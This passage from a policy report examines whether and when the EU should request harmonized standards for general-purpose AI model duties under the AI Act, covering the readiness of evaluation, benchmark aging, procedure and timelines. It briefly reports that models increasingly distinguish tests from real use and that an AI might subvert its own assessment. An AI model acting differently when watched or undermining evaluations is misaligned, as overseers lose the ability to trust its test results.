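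The case for confidentiality is much weaker for the items that the hiring company needs most. A competitor would learn very little about how to train a better model from a table showing how often this one prefers men's applications, and customers can partly reproduce the table themselves. An independent body could inspect the supplier's data records in confidence and certify what it had checked. Recital 67 already allows system providers to rely on certified services to verify their data governance. A standard would have to specify what the certifier examines, because a certificate confirming only that a bias policy exists would leave the hiring company no better informed.

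## Whether frontier risk assessment is ready for harmonized standards

Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) warned that AI standards were immature compared with those for medical devices or machinery. They expected vague standards to make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published their paper, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, five months before the Act entered into force.

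One point of comparison for AI is medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. For these tests, the Commission's technical rules specify how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which metrics to record and which scores the test must exceed. CEN and CENELEC call such requirements "objectively verifiable". Software safety has a comparable standard, IEC 61508, which assigns one of four safety levels according to the risk a failure would pose and lists what developers must do at each level. It recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems, because engineers can't check the parts of an AI system one by one as they can with ordinary code.

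Pouget and Zuhdi thought general-purpose models were the hardest case for standards, because the models have no single intended use and leading companies did not agree on the right safeguards. The Commission reads "state of the art" as well-established techniques, not the latest research, so it was unclear whether any techniques were established enough to put in a standard.

The Code now names four risks and requires scenarios for each, so providers have something more definite to analyze than "any possible use". Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and government institutes have agreed on advice for running tests. But nobody has set an acceptable level of risk. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because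 models more often distinguish tests from real use.

### Five tests of readiness

The law sets no test of when a subject is ready for a standard. The lead example and the medical tests suggest five:

- **An agreed quantity:** experts agree on what to measure, such as parts per million of lead.
- **Reproducible results:** different laboratories that test the same thing get about the same answer.
- **A link to harm:** someone has shown that a worse result means more harm.
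- **Stable practice:** providers already do roughly the same thing and will probably still do it when the standard appears.
- **Independent experts:** enough people outside the providers can write the text and check compliance.

| Duty | Agreed quantity | Reproducible results | Link to harm | Stable practice | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Partly: success on set tasks | Only with the same harness and scoring | Weak | No: tests wear out quickly | Few |
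| Risk assessment | No: thresholds differ in kind | No: companies choose the inputs | Rests on largely untested risk models | Steps yes, limits no | Very few |
| Risk mitigation | Partly: how often attackers succeed | Partly | Little evidence | No | Few |
| Incident reporting | Deadlines yes, severity no | Yes, for deadlines | Direct: a serious incident is a harm | New for AI, old in other fields | Yes, from other fields |
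| Cybersecurity | Partly: strength of the attacker | Yes, for most controls | Good for theft | Mostly | Yes |
| Documentation | Yes: a list of items | Yes, for completeness | Indirect | Mostly, through the Code's form | Yes |

The first three rows do worst on the link to harm. Most companies decide whether a risk is acceptable by checking what a model can do. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object that this uses capability as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm, and leaves out factors such as how many people want to carry out an attack. Safety benchmark scores can also mislead, because general capability often explains high scores, according to research cited by Prandi and colleagues. A provider could therefore improve its safety score just by training a larger model. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence that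 safeguards work as severely limited, because many safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record of use.

Their review also sorts open problems by cause. Of the 11 problems it lists in risk analysis, five reflect a lack of scientific consensus, four a poor fit with established risk management, and two poor implementation. Both problems it lists in documentation and incident reporting are matters of implementation. A standards committee can help improve implementation but can't create a scientific consensus. The counts are only a rough guide, since the researchers caution that an area with few listed problems may simply be unexplored.

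Experts are scarce even for the standards now in progress. When CEN-CENELEC set up a small group to finish the most delayed drafts for high-risk systems, it chose members already active in JTC 21. A new project on models would need some of the same people. The European Commission points to StandICT.eu, which has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts, but that averages less than €8,000 each and covers digital standards of every kind. Government AI safety institutes are the most promising source of more experts. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they are well placed to help because they have technical staff and can convene others, but they would have to take those staff away from testing models.

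### Process and performance standards

A process standard specifies the steps an organization must take, such as estimating the probability of each scenario and recording the source of every figure. A performance standard sets a measurable result and a test of whether a product achieves it. For example, it might require that no more than 2% of trained attackers bypass a filter within 40 hours.

A process standard requires less scientific knowledge, because nobody has to know how a test score translates into deaths. It still has to be exact enough for two auditors to agree on whether a company took the required steps. For example, an auditor can verify that each scenario has a written baseline, a named source and a signature, but can't objectively verify compliance with a requirement to "carry out adequate risk modelling".

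The European Commission has cited EN 18286, a standard mostly about procedures, because the duty it supports concerns how a company organizes its work. The Commission did so even though its request for high-risk standards calls such standards "technology-neutral and performance-based", which a purely procedural text may not seem to be. Much of Article 55 also concerns how a company organizes its work.

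Galisai (2026), of Sapienza University in Rome, proposes combining general standards, which would define the process and the evidence a company must keep, with sector profiles, which would set thresholds. The scheme is for AI systems. Because a general-purpose model has no sector, the profiles could instead cover the Code's named risks, with one for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons. A committee could then issue the general part first and add each profile when the measurements are good enough, starting with cyberattacks.

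Material for the general part already exists. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 into practices for developers of large models.

A company can follow every step of a process standard and still release a dangerous model. Evidence from other fields is encouraging, however. ISO 14001 is a process standard for environmental management that sets no limit on pollution. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than others, even after allowing for their earlier records. But regulators could measure emissions independently of the standard, so a facility that only did the paperwork risked being caught, whereas nobody has a comparable way to measure systemic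 risk.

The record is weaker in AI. Model cards, short public descriptions of a model, have become common, but Ziosi and colleagues report that developers fill in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. They also cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to a visible response. Nobody seems to have tested whether a process standard makes AI models safer. The ISO 14001 result is a reason to try one, but it doesn't prove that one would work.

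Leaving thresholds open also creates a legal risk. If a standard requires providers to set a threshold, assess the model against it and record the result, a provider could set a very lax threshold, follow every step and claim a presumption of conformity with the whole of Article 55(1)(b), including the duty to mitigate. To prevent this, the annex that matches the standard to the Act would have to limit the presumption to assessment.

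### The case for standardizing now

Vague duties are hard to enforce. If the Commission wants to fine a provider for inadequate risk assessment, it has to show what an adequate one would have been, and the provider's lawyers will offer a different account. Even a mediocre standard would at least give both sides the same text to argue about. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from several jurisdictions and found too little practical guidance on risk assessment, even where the required structure was detailed.

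Another reason to start early is that standards usually take about three years to develop, according to Pouget and Zuhdi. If the Commission waits until the science is good before requesting a standard, providers will then have to wait for the committee to write it.

Leading companies now want some kind of standards. At the G7 summit in 2026, their executives proposed sharing oversight with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges G7 leaders to accept if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a US-led body. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led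 global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he based the proposal on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices US brokers under a federal regulator. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

These proposals are good evidence of urgency, but they only weakly support a harmonized standard. A body like FINRA could replace a test in weeks, whereas a European committee would need a new draft and a new vote. Hassabis's reasons for wanting adaptable tests also support keeping the tests themselves out of a European standard.

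### The case for waiting

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts who write, use or compete with AI standards. They conclude that traditional standards bodies should handle well-established "trailing-edge" problems and form partnerships with newer, faster institutions that would handle "leading-edge" technical details. The traditional bodies are reputable, follow orderly procedures and have broad membership, but they struggle with speed, technical complexity and questions of value.

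Their case study is fairness in language models, and they don't claim that it represents every issue. One of their findings also applies poorly to the EU. Interviewees said that companies seldom adopt international AI standards because they have little incentive to, but a harmonized standard comes with a presumption of conformity, which is a strong incentive.

A weak harmonized standard is dangerous because providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the obligations it covers. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the harness. If a standard for testing dangerous capabilities required a harness that understated them in the same way, a provider could report the lower score and still be presumed compliant. Without such a standard, the provider has to justify its choice of harness.

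Some critics think current practice is too poor to serve as the basis for a standard. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) examined five companies' frameworks and found that they fell short of the baseline for risk assessment in mature fields. MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, adds that no other field has to assess something that might subvert the assessment. Companies have since revised some of these frameworks, but a committee that turned leading providers' practices into a standard would still be giving official approval to methods whose main merit is that those providers use them.

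The Commission seems to have chosen to wait. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission wanted to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. He also noted that technical advances and changes in the law could make the eventual standards less relevant. Waiting is easier to defend if the Commission uses the time to collect evidence, for example by comparing how signatories measure the same risk in their Model Reports.

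### Convergence among companies

If companies' risk assessment methods are converging, a standards committee can write down what they share. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies have much in common, including when they call for model evaluations, how they arrange oversight and how they are updated. It also finds substantial differences. NVIDIA and Cohere, for example, emphasize risks in particular domains of use rather than catastrophic risks.

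Companies differ even more in how they measure risk. To calculate marginal risk, some compare a model with human performance, while others compare it with their own previous model, a competitor's model or the world at an earlier date. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Railways can apply this rule because existing trains change little. But the baseline for AI models changes with every release, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise unnoticed while each company truthfully reports a small increase.

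*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' frontier safety frameworks with international risk management standards to find where the two agree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A standard could borrow this method because it lets outsiders check what each company has committed to do, though not whether the company does it.

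Companies have therefore converged more on the steps of risk assessment than on the details of each step. That is enough agreement for a standard on the steps, but not for one on limits. Agreement on the steps may also be largely due to the Code, which obliges signatories to follow the same cycle, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that experts independently find the cycle sound.

### How long benchmarks last

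AI models now master hard benchmarks faster than committees write standards. The clearest case is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score had risen from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. The table compares FrontierMath Tier 4 with three other benchmarks, using figures from ARC Prize, METR and OpenAI.

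| Benchmark | Start | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025: about 5% | September 2026: 97.6% on a corrected set | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026: 0.5% | September 2026: 62.7% | Under 6 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | August 2024: released | February 2026: OpenAI rejects it as a measure of coding ability | 18 months |
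| METR's revised software tasks | January 2026: released | May 2026: unreliable above 16 hours | About 4 months |

The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. These changes don't explain the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on all of them would have been only about 9% on the rest.

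SWE-bench Verified failed for different reasons. OpenAI found that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier trained GPT-4 partly on data from two mathematics benchmarks.

If each benchmark lasts 14 months, two successive tests would expire before a committee that took three years could publish its standard. Updating a standard often takes more than five years, according to Pouget and Zuhdi, which is long enough for four more tests to expire. European standards should therefore not require a particular benchmark.

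But the argument from aging is weaker than its supporters suppose. The rules for running tests age slowly. Evaluators will still need repeated runs, confidence intervals and a record of the harness in 2030, whatever the tasks are. A saturated test is also still of some use to a regulator. If a provider must add safeguards once a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks, a score of 98% clearly shows that the safeguards are required. The test can no longer show which of two models above that threshold is more dangerous, but the rule may not depend on that comparison. A test whose answers have leaked, or which rejects correct solutions, is useless both for applying the threshold and for comparing models.

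### Aviation and steam boilers

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* recommends learning from industries such as nuclear energy and aviation instead of inventing risk management from scratch. AI lacks a numerical limit like the one in US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

European aviation guidance explains how regulators arrived at that figure. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures this serious and divided the rate by 100, which gives one per billion hours for each. The calculation depends on decades of flight and accident records. Model providers can count how often their models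 are used, but there has been no series of AI-enabled epidemics from which to calculate a rate.

Steam boilers had a standard long before engineers understood them well. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, after decades of explosions. Engineers could not reliably find hidden cracks, so the code generally called for a new boiler to be five times as strong as its working pressure required. Later editions reduced this safety factor to four and then to 3.5 as materials, calculation and inspection improved.

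The boiler code is the better precedent for standardizing early, because it used a large margin to make up for missing knowledge. Similarly, if experts would worry about a model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks, an AI standard could require safeguards for any model that solves a tenth of them. However, boiler engineers could measure pressure and wall thickness, and they could burst a boiler to check their calculations. No one can say whether a fivefold margin on hacking tasks gives a fivefold margin of safety or almost none. The approach is therefore worth trying first for cyberattacks, the risk easiest to check against past damage.

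### Thresholds as political decisions

Some organizations object to standards bodies setting these numbers, even if the science is good. The consumer group ANEC and the digital rights network EDRi argue, in a statement quoted by Pouget and Zuhdi, that decisions with severe consequences for people's rights "need to remain within the remit of the democratic process". Standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were also reluctant to set limits for risks to fundamental rights, because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority.

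The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* adds that industry leads the organizations that write AI standards, while regulators still disagree about what terms like "fairness" mean in practice. The European Ombudsman, which examines complaints about EU institutions, recognized that the request for standards for high-risk AI requires CEN and CENELEC to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry concerned, among other things, transparency and the range of experts in JTC 21.

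Practice in older industries supports this position. The United Kingdom's nuclear regulator treats an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must generally reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A public authority published these limits, and engineers work out how a plant can meet them.

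Deciding how much risk is acceptable is hard to separate from designing the tests, because some technical choices also affect how much danger the public bears. Suppose a public authority requires extra safeguards once a model can solve 50% of a certain kind of hacking task, and a standards committee decides how many tasks to use. A model that would solve 55% in the long run has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50% on a test with 100 tasks, but only about a 2% chance on a test with 400. The committee's choice would considerably change how well the rule protects the public, even with the same threshold. An authority that sets a threshold should therefore also set the highest acceptable chance that the test will miss a model above it.

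Pouget and Zuhdi recommended that the Commission write guidelines or common specifications on risks to fundamental rights, such as a rule that a consistent 20% difference in job evaluation scores between protected groups calls for further investigation. The Commission cannot adopt common specifications for model duties until a standardization request has failed, but it could publish guidelines on acceptable systemic risk. Providers could challenge the guidelines in court, and any numerical limit would be hard to defend because there would be little evidence for it. Under the Code, each provider instead chooses its own limit, based on the same limited evidence and with a commercial interest in the result.

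## A standardization request for general-purpose models

The European standards bodies cannot give model providers a harmonized standard until the European Commission requests one. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardization, sets out the procedure, and Article 40 of the AI Act requires some additional consultations. The Commission has not issued a request for the duties in Articles 53 and 55. If it issued one in 2027, providers would probably have to wait until 2030 or later for the first cited standard.

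### From work programme to citation

In an annual work programme, the Commission first lists the standards it plans to request. It then drafts the request, a formal decision whose annexes name the standards and describe what they must cover. The general law requires it to consult the standards bodies and the stakeholder organizations that receive EU money to take part in standardization. Article 40(2) also requires it to consult the AI Board and the advisory forum, a group drawn from industry, civil society and academia. Others can comment through the Commission's *Notification system*, which allows four weeks for feedback on some types of notice.

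| Step | Who decides | How a request for model standards could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Work programme | Commission | The Commission leaves the model duties out |
| Draft and consultation | Commission | Disputes about scope delay the draft |
| Committee vote | Representatives of the member states | Too few states support the draft |
| Acceptance, within one month | The standards bodies | They refuse, for instance because they lack experts |
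| Drafting | A technical committee | The experts disagree or miss the deadline |
| Public enquiry and vote | National standards bodies | Heavy criticism sends the text back |
| Assessment | Commission | The text does not match the law |
| Citation | Commission | The Commission declines to cite the text, or cites only part of it |

Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

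Standards for general-purpose models are most likely to run into problems during drafting and assessment. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that its own officials will assess the standards for high-risk systems using a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. About a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their structure and how they fitted together.

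One criterion on the checklist is that tests should be reproducible, which would be difficult for evaluations whose results depend on the harness. A more troublesome criterion is that requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not a company's competence or resources. A standard on incident reporting is almost entirely about what a company does, and a clause on the qualifications of evaluation teams would also be about the company. The Commission evidently does not always apply this criterion strictly, since it has cited EN 18286, the quality management standard. A request for model standards should still state that they may set requirements for the provider.

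### The scope of the existing request

The European Commission adopted its first AI standardization request on 22 May 2023, before the Act was law, and replaced it two years later with the current text, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613. Its title limits it to "high-risk AI-systems".

The ten items in its first annex do not cover models, although some have general names, such as "risk management systems for AI systems". The second annex ties the standards to Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, which all concern high-risk systems, and does not mention Article 53 or 55. It also requires the drafters to take particular account of Chapters I, IV and IX of the Act, but does not list Chapter V, which contains the model duties.

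If CEN and CENELEC wrote a standard for models on their own initiative, it would not be a harmonized standard, because the Commission had not requested it. The Commission could amend M/613 to request one, and it may soon have to reopen the text anyway. The deadline in M/613 was 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after adoption, and the decision expires on 28 February 2027. If some high-risk standards are still unfinished by then, the Commission will need to extend the request or issue a new one, and could add the model duties at the same time.

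### The work programmes

The Commission did once plan to request standards for these duties. The European Commission's *The 2025 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (2025), published in March of that year, contains 78 actions. Action 11 calls for harmonized standards and other documents on three subjects:

- the requirements for high-risk systems
- "obligations for providers of general-purpose artificial intelligence models"
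- the resource efficiency of AI systems and the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models

M/613 followed three months later and covered only the requirements for high-risk systems.

The European Commission's *Programa de trabajo de la Unión de 2026 sobre normalización europea* (2026) includes AI among its strategic priorities, unlike in 2025. The entry on AI announces the preparation of a standardization request on resource use and energy-efficient models, but does not cover the other obligations for general-purpose models.

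The Commission has probably set aside the part of its 2025 plan that covered standards for model duties other than energy. The 2026 entry repeats the energy part in more detail and explains how the new request would fit with M/613. If the Commission still intended to request standards for the other duties soon, it would naturally have included them there. That part of the plan could still stand, however, because the 2026 programme states that it does not repeat actions from earlier years that are still to be carried out.

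A third planning document, the Rolling Plan for ICT Standardisation, shows no sign of a change. The Commission updates it every year with a panel of stakeholders, and the 2026 edition contains about 260 actions. StandICT.eu's list of new and substantially revised chapters in that edition includes secure chips, data and cybersecurity, but not AI.

### Energy-efficient models

Article 40(2) requires the Commission to ask for documents on reducing the resources that AI systems consume and on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Neither subject is among the ten items in M/613. In March 2026, more than 19 months after the Act entered into force, the Commission was still preparing a request.

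The planned request would cover methods for measuring energy use over a system's life, templates for reporting it, and documents on developing, training and running general-purpose models efficiently. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study for the Commission that provides some of the groundwork and may also lead to an energy label for AI. But the Commission ranked energy reporting among the lower priorities for its secondary legislation under the Act in early 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays an internal note seen by MLex.

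In October, the European Ombudsman closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy by urging the Commission to do more (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have issued the energy request by late November.

This would be the first request to mention general-purpose models, but it would do little to improve their providers' legal position. Providers must already document each model's known or estimated energy use, and a harmonized standard on measurement could help them meet that one requirement. For energy-efficient development, Article 40(2) refers only to "deliverables", a term that includes technical reports and other documents that carry no presumption of conformity.

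### The decision to wait

The omission of the other duties is consistent with MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, which reports that the Commission is delaying the launch of standards for general-purpose models and will test the Code first. The Commission does not seem to have announced this policy formally, so the evidence for it is MLex's reporting and the Commission's actions since.

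The European Commission's actions since then are consistent with waiting. The internal note of early 2026 put the procedure for enforcing the model rules first. That month, the Commission told the Ombudsman what it might do about late standards, but discussed only providers of high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC Welcome the European Commission’s Annual Union Work Programme 2026* mentions JTC 21's work on AI but no preparation for model standards.

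The Commission has meanwhile been developing material that a future committee could use. Its October report on Commitment 8 includes a checklist for assigning responsibility for risk. The AI Office also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Both documents support the Code for now, but an evaluation standard would also have to specify who may test a model.

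### When a standard could arrive

EN 18286 is the only completed example under the Act. Its adoption in July 2026 came about 38 months after the first request, and it took effect as a harmonized standard three months later. If a model standard took equally long, the dates would be:

| Commission adopts the request | First standard adopted (38 months) | First standard cited (41 months) |
|---|---|---|
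| January 2027 | March 2030 | June 2030 |
| July 2027 | September 2030 | December 2030 |
| December 2027 | February 2031 | May 2031 |

This agrees with Bertuzzi's 2025 report that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. But one standard is weak evidence, and it was the fastest of its group. Most of the others were still unfinished in November 2026, 42 months after the request. JTC 21 had also existed for almost two years when the request arrived.

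The table leaves out the time needed to prepare a request, which can be long. The Commission announced in February 2024 that it would revise its first AI request and adopted the new version 16 months later, although the list of standards stayed the same. If it announced a request for models in March 2027 and again took 16 months, it would adopt the request in July 2028, and the first standard would follow in September 2031.

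Several steps could speed up the work. The committee could start from the Code and the International Network's advice on evaluation, whereas JTC 21 began with a law that was still changing. Limiting the request to one or two process standards would avoid the hardest scientific questions. CEN and CENELEC could again let a draft skip the final vote, and the Commission could pay for experts through grants, as it has for the high-risk standards.

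The shortage of experts, however, would slow the work, because JTC 21 will still be busy in 2027 with unfinished drafts and second versions of the rushed ones. A single dispute, for example over how much access outside evaluators must have, could delay the text by months.

The EU may also change the procedure. The European Commission's *Commission work programme* (2025) scheduled a proposal to update the standardization rules for the third quarter of 2026, as part of a planned European Product Act. Officials presented the subject to member states in May, in *Standardisation in the European Product Act* (2026), and the Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026) scheduled another presentation for 2 June.

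New rules could shorten the procedure or make it easier for the Commission to step in when standards are late. They are unlikely to help a request issued in early 2027, because Parliament and the Council must first agree on them. The current regulation took about 16 months from proposal to adoption. The reform could even cause delay if the Commission held back new requests until it knew the final rules.

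### What a request could ask for

The Commission could put all the standards for general-purpose models in one request with staggered deadlines. The order below starts with the duty that is easiest to standardize.

| Order | Standard | What the request could ask for | Duty it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident reporting | Types of incident, a severity scale, a common data format and a rule on when the reporting period starts | Article 55(1)(c) |
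| 2 | Evaluation procedure | Rules for planning, eliciting, repeating and reporting tests, including adversarial tests | Article 55(1)(a) |
| 3 | Tests of safeguards | The attackers' skill, time and budget, and a measure of how often they complete a harmful task | Part of the mitigation duty in Article 55(1)(b) |
| 4 | Risk assessment | Common terms, required steps and records | The assessment duty in Article 55(1)(b) |

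Cybersecurity could proceed in parallel, since it needs different experts.

The request would also have to say that the standards must not name particular benchmarks, whose tasks become outdated within months, or set an acceptable level of risk. M/613 provides a useful precedent because its definition of the state of the art need not include research "still in an experimental stage". If a new request kept this definition, the committee would have a reason to reject an untested formula for calculating systemic risk.

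Christoph argues against treating evaluation, documentation and incident reporting as separate tasks. Evaluations produce claims about risk, documentation lets another regulator check those claims, and incident reports show where they were wrong. His argument supports a single request, since an incident report is much less useful if it describes a capability in different terms from the evaluation that missed it. The committee could still agree on the shared terms first and publish the incident standard before it finishes the one on evaluation.

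A short deadline would also let the Commission step in sooner, because it may legally write common specifications if standards do not arrive on time. The first AI request allowed 23 months, and EN 18286 missed that deadline by more than a year. A deadline of 24 months for incident reporting and 36 months for the rest would be demanding but not unreasonable.

### Who would write the standards

JTC 21 is the obvious choice. Its members know the Act and have learned what the Commission expects from a draft. The main objection is its workload. A separate working group for models would only partly relieve this if the same experts joined.

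ETSI has already published a security baseline for AI models and systems, so it would be a good candidate to write the cybersecurity standard. The Commission did not address M/613 to ETSI, though it told CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account. Companies can join ETSI directly, which attracts large technology firms and worries their critics. A 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012 limits the firms' influence by letting only national standards bodies decide whether to accept standardization requests and adopt the resulting standards.

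CEN and CENELEC could also adopt an international standard from ISO and IEC. This would save time and help companies that sell worldwide, and the European Commission says international standards are preferred in European standardization where they fit the law. But they may not fit. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management, unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. ISO management standards generally define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, which can include its profits, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage the first kind of risk well while exposing the public to the second. An international standard on how to run and report tests would raise fewer such problems, because it need not define which risks matter.

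### The influence of a few companies

A standard for machinery affects thousands of manufacturers with competing interests, whereas the duties in Article 55 apply to only a few providers, and most of the leading ones are American. These companies have most of the relevant data and many of the experts, so a committee that excluded them would probably write requirements that nobody could carry out. They can take part through national standards bodies in the countries where they have offices.

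Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies are overrepresented in JTC 21. The European Commission replied that industry has the necessary expertise and is the main user of standards. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's members.

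That figure may understate industry's presence, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with industry clients. The complaint asked for consultants to disclose whom they represent. The Commission holds no official statistics, and CEN-CENELEC's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It is also hard to tell from a headcount who has time to write the drafts. The four stakeholder organizations with a formal role, which represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups, together receive an average of about €4.2 million a year from the EU for all their standards work.

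Members of JTC 21 also work under confidentiality rules. They may not reveal who said what in a meeting unless it is in the official minutes or the speaker consents, and working documents are not public. If an employee of a model provider persuaded the committee to weaken a clause on outside evaluation, the public would see the weaker clause in the enquiry but could not find out where it came from.

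The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission defended the confidentiality, arguing that the Court of Justice's ruling on access to harmonized standards does not extend to drafts, because a draft has no legal effect and so is not part of EU law. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho accepted that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring. But she pointed out that the Court had not ruled either way on agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness.

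The European Ombudsman announced the result of the inquiry on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to do what it asked for, but a new standardization request would be a good opportunity to do it. M/613 already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report on how they involve different stakeholders. A request for models could also require them to publish each expert's employer or clients, along with minutes of the decisions on each draft. CEN and CENELEC might refuse a request on those terms, but they would have less reason to if the Commission offered money for the extra work and let them withhold trade secrets.

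### A revised Code, common specifications or a standard

The Commission can also make the duties for general-purpose models more precise by encouraging a revision of the Code or, if a standardization request fails, by writing common specifications.

| Instrument | Earliest likely result | What it would give providers | Who favors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Code | Autumn 2027, if work starts in early 2027 and again takes nine months | Clearer measures for signatories, but no presumption of conformity | The Commission, judging by its decision to test the Code first |
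| Common specifications | 2028, if the standards bodies quickly refuse a request made in 2027 | A presumption of conformity | Pouget and Zuhdi, for risks to fundamental rights |
| Harmonized standard | 2030 | A presumption of conformity | Christoph, for a shared system of evaluation, documentation and incident reporting |

The Commission no longer has a fourth option, which was to adopt the Code through an implementing act and so give it general validity throughout the EU. Someone who complained to the Ombudsman about the Code had suggested this, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The Omnibus removed the power five months after the Ombudsman's inquiry opened.

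Revising the Code is the quickest option and the easiest to correct. It would suit matters that change often, such as how to elicit a model's abilities. However, a revised Code would not bind Meta or any other company that refuses to sign.

Common specifications would reach those companies more effectively, since a provider that rejected them would have to justify an equivalent solution. The Commission would also be publicly responsible for the result, which is an advantage where the rules involve political choices. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications even for high-risk systems, where the standards were already late. Issuing a request in the hope that CEN and CENELEC would refuse it would also be a strange strategy. And the Commission would need the same scarce experts as a standards committee.

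The Commission should probably revise the Code and, in 2027, request standards on incident reporting and evaluation procedure. Waiting to standardize risk assessment makes sense because experience with the Code may still show which methods work. Waiting is harder to justify for incident reporting, because the break-in at Hugging Face and the cases that followed have already exposed the main gaps.

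The Commission can request a standard without committing to cite it. It would have about three years of experience with the Code before it had to decide, and it could refuse to cite a standard that this experience had shown to be wrong. This addresses the strongest argument for waiting, which is that a standard could lock in the wrong method and give it a presumption of conformity. If the Commission instead waits until the test of the Code is over, it will have the same evidence, but providers will have to wait another three years or more for a standard.
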